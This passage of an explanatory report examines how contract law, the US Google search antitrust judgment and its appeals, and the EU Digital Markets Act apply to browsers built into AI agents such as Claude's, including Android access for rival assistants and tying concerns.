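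If Amazon wins on contract law, the location of the browser may matter much less, because other websites could write similar bans into their terms, and those bans might cover extensions, built-in browsers and cloud browsers equally. The user could be the one who suffers, because the user agreed to the terms and the site can close their account. If Perplexity wins, websites would probably put more effort into detecting agents, which is likely to hurt cloud browsers first.

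Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers, so it may be slower to confront Anthropic, though a business relationship didn't protect Meta. The risk is probably smaller for much of the work Anthropic recommends for Cowork. For example, a supplier wants its invoices paid and earns nothing from showing the bookkeeper ads, so it has little reason to care whether the bookkeeper or Claude downloads the invoices.

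## Do competition rules reach browsers inside AI agents?

Competition rules barely reach browsers inside AI agents. The most important ones, a US judgment on Google's search monopoly and the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), apply to Google and a few other very large companies, but not to Anthropic. Both somewhat help rival AI companies against Google, but neither clearly stops Google from favouring Gemini in Chrome.

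### The US case and the demand to sell Chrome

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google for illegally protecting its search monopoly. The case was mainly about contracts under which Google paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. It paid them $26.3 billion in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that these deals broke the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies.

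The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) explains how Google's default-search deals kept competitors weak. About half of all US searches went through defaults that the contracts reserved for Google. A search engine learns from which results people click on, and better results attract more users and advertising money. Google could spend that money on the next round of deals. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of search data, an amount that would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect.

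Chrome had a smaller part in the case. Google makes its own search engine Chrome's default, and about 20 percent of US searches went through that default, but the government never claimed that this was illegal. It asked the court to make Google sell Chrome anyway, so that other search engines could compete for the default. The sale would have included Chromium, the code that Edge, Comet and Dia are built on.

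In September 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that he couldn't attribute enough of Google's dominance to the illegal contracts, because Google had also built the best search engine. The case concerned only the US market, but more than 80 percent of Chrome's users were outside the United States. Chrome also relied on Google for sign-in, security and updates, and Mehta doubted that a new owner could replace these without making the browser worse. He had the same worry about Chromium, so a sale could also have hurt the AI companies that build on it.

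### What the judgment says about AI

Mehta still extended the judgment to AI products. No witness at the 2023 trial had described AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. The government feared that Google would use the same kind of deals to make Gemini dominant.

For six years, Google can't make exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It can't require a phone maker to install Gemini in return for Google's app store, or forbid the phone maker from also offering a rival's AI product or browser. It may still pay for default placement, but it can't make the payments depend on keeping that default for more than a year.

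These limits would also apply if Google paid Anthropic to be the default search engine in Claude's browser, a deal neither company has announced. Anthropic could still offer other search engines, and could change the default after a year.

Google must also share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results and text ads for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its queries, and the limit then falls each year. AI companies can qualify if they meet security and privacy standards and show that they plan to compete in or with the search market. This could help an agent looking for a new supplier for the bookkeeper, because the agent's developer could get results directly from Google without sending the agent to Google's website. But it isn't clear whether Anthropic, which sells an assistant rather than a search engine,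 would qualify.

All these terms concern Google's dealings with other companies. Mehta refused to make Google show a choice screen, where users pick a search engine from a list, or to bar it from favouring its own AI in its own products. He also refused to make Google notify the government of certain new investments, so the judgment didn't require it to report the shares it bought in Anthropic in 2026.

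### The appeals in December 2026

The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, but both sides have appealed. Google announced its appeal in January. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argued on Google's behalf that people use Google because they want to. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google wants the appeals court to reverse the finding that it broke the law or, failing that, to remove the duties to share data and supply results and ads.

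The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeal on the day the judgment took effect, but no one is now asking the appeals court to make Google sell Chrome. In its October brief, the US Department of Justice states that the government isn't appealing that part of the decision. Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) could give the impression that the sale was back in dispute, because it described the appeal as one against the ruling in which Google had avoided a sale.

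The government instead wants to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, the states argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists make a similar case in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*. Mehta had accepted that a ban could help competition, but he thought it might cripple some of the companies that receive the money, including browser makers. A ban is therefore a difficult trade-off for anyone who wants more alternatives to Chrome, because some of them depend on Google's payments.

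The appeals were still undecided in early December 2026. Both sides had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date by 21 October, and it doesn't appear to have announced one since.

The data sharing has also been slow to start. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google didn't yet have to provide any data, because the committee overseeing the work hadn't settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who qualifies. In late October the two sides were still arguing about how to carry out the judgment. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported that Google told the trial court the government was demanding more than Mehta had intended.

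### Chrome under the Digital Markets Act

Under the EU's DMA, by contrast, the European Commission can impose duties on a company without first proving that it broke competition law. The Commission designates a very large company as a gatekeeper and lists the services through which the company controls an important route between businesses and consumers. The duties apply to those services.

The Commission normally presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company is either worth at least €75 billion or has yearly EU sales of at least €7.5 billion. The service usually has to reach those user numbers three years in a row. The Commission can also designate a smaller company after an investigation, or exempt a service that meets the thresholds. It exempted Microsoft's browser, Edge,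 in February 2024, although Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows.

The European Commission designated Chrome, along with Google Search, Android and several other services, on 6 September 2023, and Google has had to comply fully since 7 March 2024, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Article 6(3) of the DMA contains the rule on choice screens. A gatekeeper must let people easily change default settings in its operating system, virtual assistant or browser that steer them to its own products. When someone first uses one of its designated browsers, search engines or assistants, it must also ask them to choose from a list of the main alternatives. The choice covers two kinds of default:

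- the browser, search engine or assistant that the gatekeeper's operating system uses
- the search engine that the gatekeeper's browser or assistant uses

On Android phones in the EU, Google therefore has to ask people which browser and search engine they want. On a Windows computer, where Google doesn't control the operating system, Chrome asks only about the search engine.

### Would a choice screen cover Claude's browser?

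According to TNW, an AI company can avoid the choice screen by putting a browser inside an app. Anthropic isn't a gatekeeper, so Claude's users never see that screen.

The DMA's duties don't apply to Claude's browser because the Commission hasn't designated Anthropic. Being built into Claude doesn't exempt the browser, since the DMA's definition of a web browser expressly includes browsers embedded in other software. Claude's browser could therefore count as one. Claude itself might count as a virtual assistant, since that definition covers software that carries out tasks by giving access to other services. A standalone browser from Anthropic would also be free of the duties, as Comet is.

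Designation wouldn't produce the screen TNW has in mind either. Anthropic has no operating system, so it doesn't set a system-wide default browser. If the Commission designated Claude's browser, Anthropic would have to ask users which search engine the browser should use, but not whether Claude should work in Firefox, Opera or Anthropic's own browser.

Anthropic would also have to let people easily change defaults that steer them to its own services. Its current setting offers only its own browser and Chrome. A regulator might consider that too narrow, but the dispute would be about the setting and would not necessarily lead to a choice screen.

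The Commission has been making Google admit rival assistants on Android under Article 6(7), which gives other companies access to features of a gatekeeper's operating system. TNW mistakenly attributed this to Article 6(3). The difference matters because access to Android may help Anthropic much more than a choice screen would.

### Does the gap matter yet?

The gap probably matters little for now. A choice screen is meant to offset the advantage of a company whose product comes preinstalled on a phone or computer. Someone who uses Claude's browser has already chosen to install Claude, and still has Chrome, Safari or another browser for everything else. Requiring newcomers to promote their competitors, as Google must, would make it harder for them to challenge Google.

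Choice screens also have a mixed record. Mehta wasn't convinced that they increase competition between search engines, and the government's own economist testified that Europe's efforts had hardly changed the market. But Opera credits the EU's browser screen on iPhones with some of its growth, so the screens may help small browsers more than small search engines.

Anthropic's market value is already far above €75 billion, so it remains below the thresholds mainly because it has too few users. If agents became a common way to use the web, an AI company could have tens of millions of European users for years before the Commission presumed it was a gatekeeper. An investigation could allow the Commission to designate it sooner, but many people might have settled on one agent by then.

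Even then, a list of browsers would be an odd remedy, because a bookkeeper who has Claude collect invoices has little reason to care which browser displays the supplier's page. The choice of search engine would matter more if Claude were looking for a new supplier and always used a search engine whose owner paid Anthropic. Letting users choose the search engine would address part of that problem, but Article 6(3) doesn't provide a choice screen for the shops, payment services or travel sites that an agent might favour.

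### Opening Android to other assistants

The DMA's biggest effect on AI agents so far is on phones. On 16 July 2026, after about six months of proceedings, the Commission ordered Google to give other companies' AI services the same access to Android as Gemini. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes eleven features that Google must open, free of charge:

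| Purpose | Features | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Home button; wake word, such as "Hey Google" | No |
| Understanding what the user is doing | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context; live input from the screen, camera and microphone | For app data and suggestions |
| Acting for the user | Functions that apps offer to assistants; screen automation; phone settings | For all three |
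| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device AI models; other companies' on-device models; running in the background | No |

Screen automation is the function closest to a browser agent. Gemini can open an app in a separate virtual window and carry out tasks in it while the user does something else. In the Commission's example, an assistant reads a shopping list in one app and orders the items in a supermarket's app. Google currently reserves this function for its own services.

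This could partly make up for the lack of Chrome extensions on phones. If Claude gets the same access, it could use a supplier's app on the bookkeeper's Android phone, and perhaps open the supplier's website in a browser app. The browser use is uncertain because the Commission doesn't say whether assistants must be allowed to control Chrome.

Google has until 1 August 2027 to provide most of the features to European users, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The measures apply to Android phones from other manufacturers as well as Google's own, and Google can't give access only to the assistant the user has set as the default.

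Before the decision was final, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the draft measures substantive and well targeted. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) was more critical of the final version, because certification gives Google back some of the discretion the draft had taken away. This criticism is especially relevant to agents because all three features that let an assistant act for the user are among the five that can require certification.

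The Commission added safeguards. Google must consult on the certification terms, apply them equally and decide on each application within four weeks. Google can require privacy and security standards but no further commercial conditions, and independent bodies can also certify assistants. Some kind of check seems sensible for software that can read the screen and send messages, since prompt injection is a danger there too. But Google will write the first draft of the certification terms its competitors have to meet.

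A second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data with eligible search engines in the EU from January 2027. AI chatbots with search functions can qualify, so the US and European data rules could help some of the same companies.

### Can Google favour Gemini in Chrome?

The US government made the best argument against this during the remedies case. It feared that Google would favour its AI in its own products if it could no longer buy exclusive placement from other companies. It pointed to Chrome, where typing "@Gemini" in the address bar sends a question to Gemini, and to Google's efforts to make Gemini the browser's main agent. Evidence about search defaults supports this fear, because many people never change a default or even know that they can.

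Mehta replied that AI companies commonly distribute their AI through their own products. Meta offered its AI in Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI offered Grok in X, Microsoft had put Copilot in Edge, and Perplexity had just launched a browser with its own answer engine. Stopping only Google from doing this would put it at a disadvantage in a market he considered highly competitive. The government also hadn't proved that favouring Google's own products in Chrome was illegal, so he had no legal basis for a ban.

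The legal point is strong, but the comparison with Perplexity is weaker. People have to install Comet to get the assistant Perplexity puts in it, while Gemini in Chrome reaches people who chose the browser years ago for other reasons. Google also hadn't launched auto browse when Mehta ruled, so he was judging a less capable product than the agent Google now sells. He did say he could change the judgment if Google tried to get around it.

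The DMA doesn't settle the question either. The Android decision covers features of the operating system, and Article 6(7) applies to operating systems and virtual assistants, not to browsers. So Anthropic can't use either to demand that Google give Claude the same place in Chrome's autofill menu as Gemini. The DMA's ban on self-preference applies to rankings, such as the order of search results. The Commission has a separate case about Google favouring its own services in Search, including Gemini's role in AI-written answers. That case was still open in July, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* (2026).

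Rivals may have a better argument under Article 6(3), which requires Google to let people easily change browser defaults that steer them to its own services. They could say that the Gemini button is such a default. Google could answer that the button is a feature of Chrome and that people can ignore it or install an extension. The July decisions don't address this question.

### Can an AI company tie a browser to its agent?

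TNW's other objection, that nobody asked users whether they wanted this browser, comes close to a complaint about tying, which in competition law means making customers who want one product take another as well. The objection is stronger because new Cowork users get Anthropic's browser by default, and the US case suggests that most will keep it. Mozilla could build a better browser for agents and still have no way to offer it to Claude's users. If much of the web's traffic moved to agents, independent browser makers could lose it without having had a chance to compete.

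Mehta's reasoning applies here too. He treated Perplexity's combination of a browser and an AI service as normal competition, and Anthropic's is less restrictive because users can keep their existing browser. The built-in browser also gave Cowork users an alternative to Chrome.

Tying usually becomes illegal only when a company has a lot of power over the product people want. In July 2026 the EU's highest court confirmed a €4.125 billion fine against Google over its conduct with Android, as PPC Land reported. Part of the case concerned Google's requirement that phone makers install Google Search and Chrome to get its app store. Phone makers could hardly sell an Android phone without that store, whereas a company that dislikes Claude's browser can use ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot instead.

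This could change if one agent became as hard to avoid at work as Google's app store is on Android. Regulators could then act without first designating its developer under the DMA, because the ordinary competition laws that Google broke with its search contracts and Android deals apply to any company with that much power.
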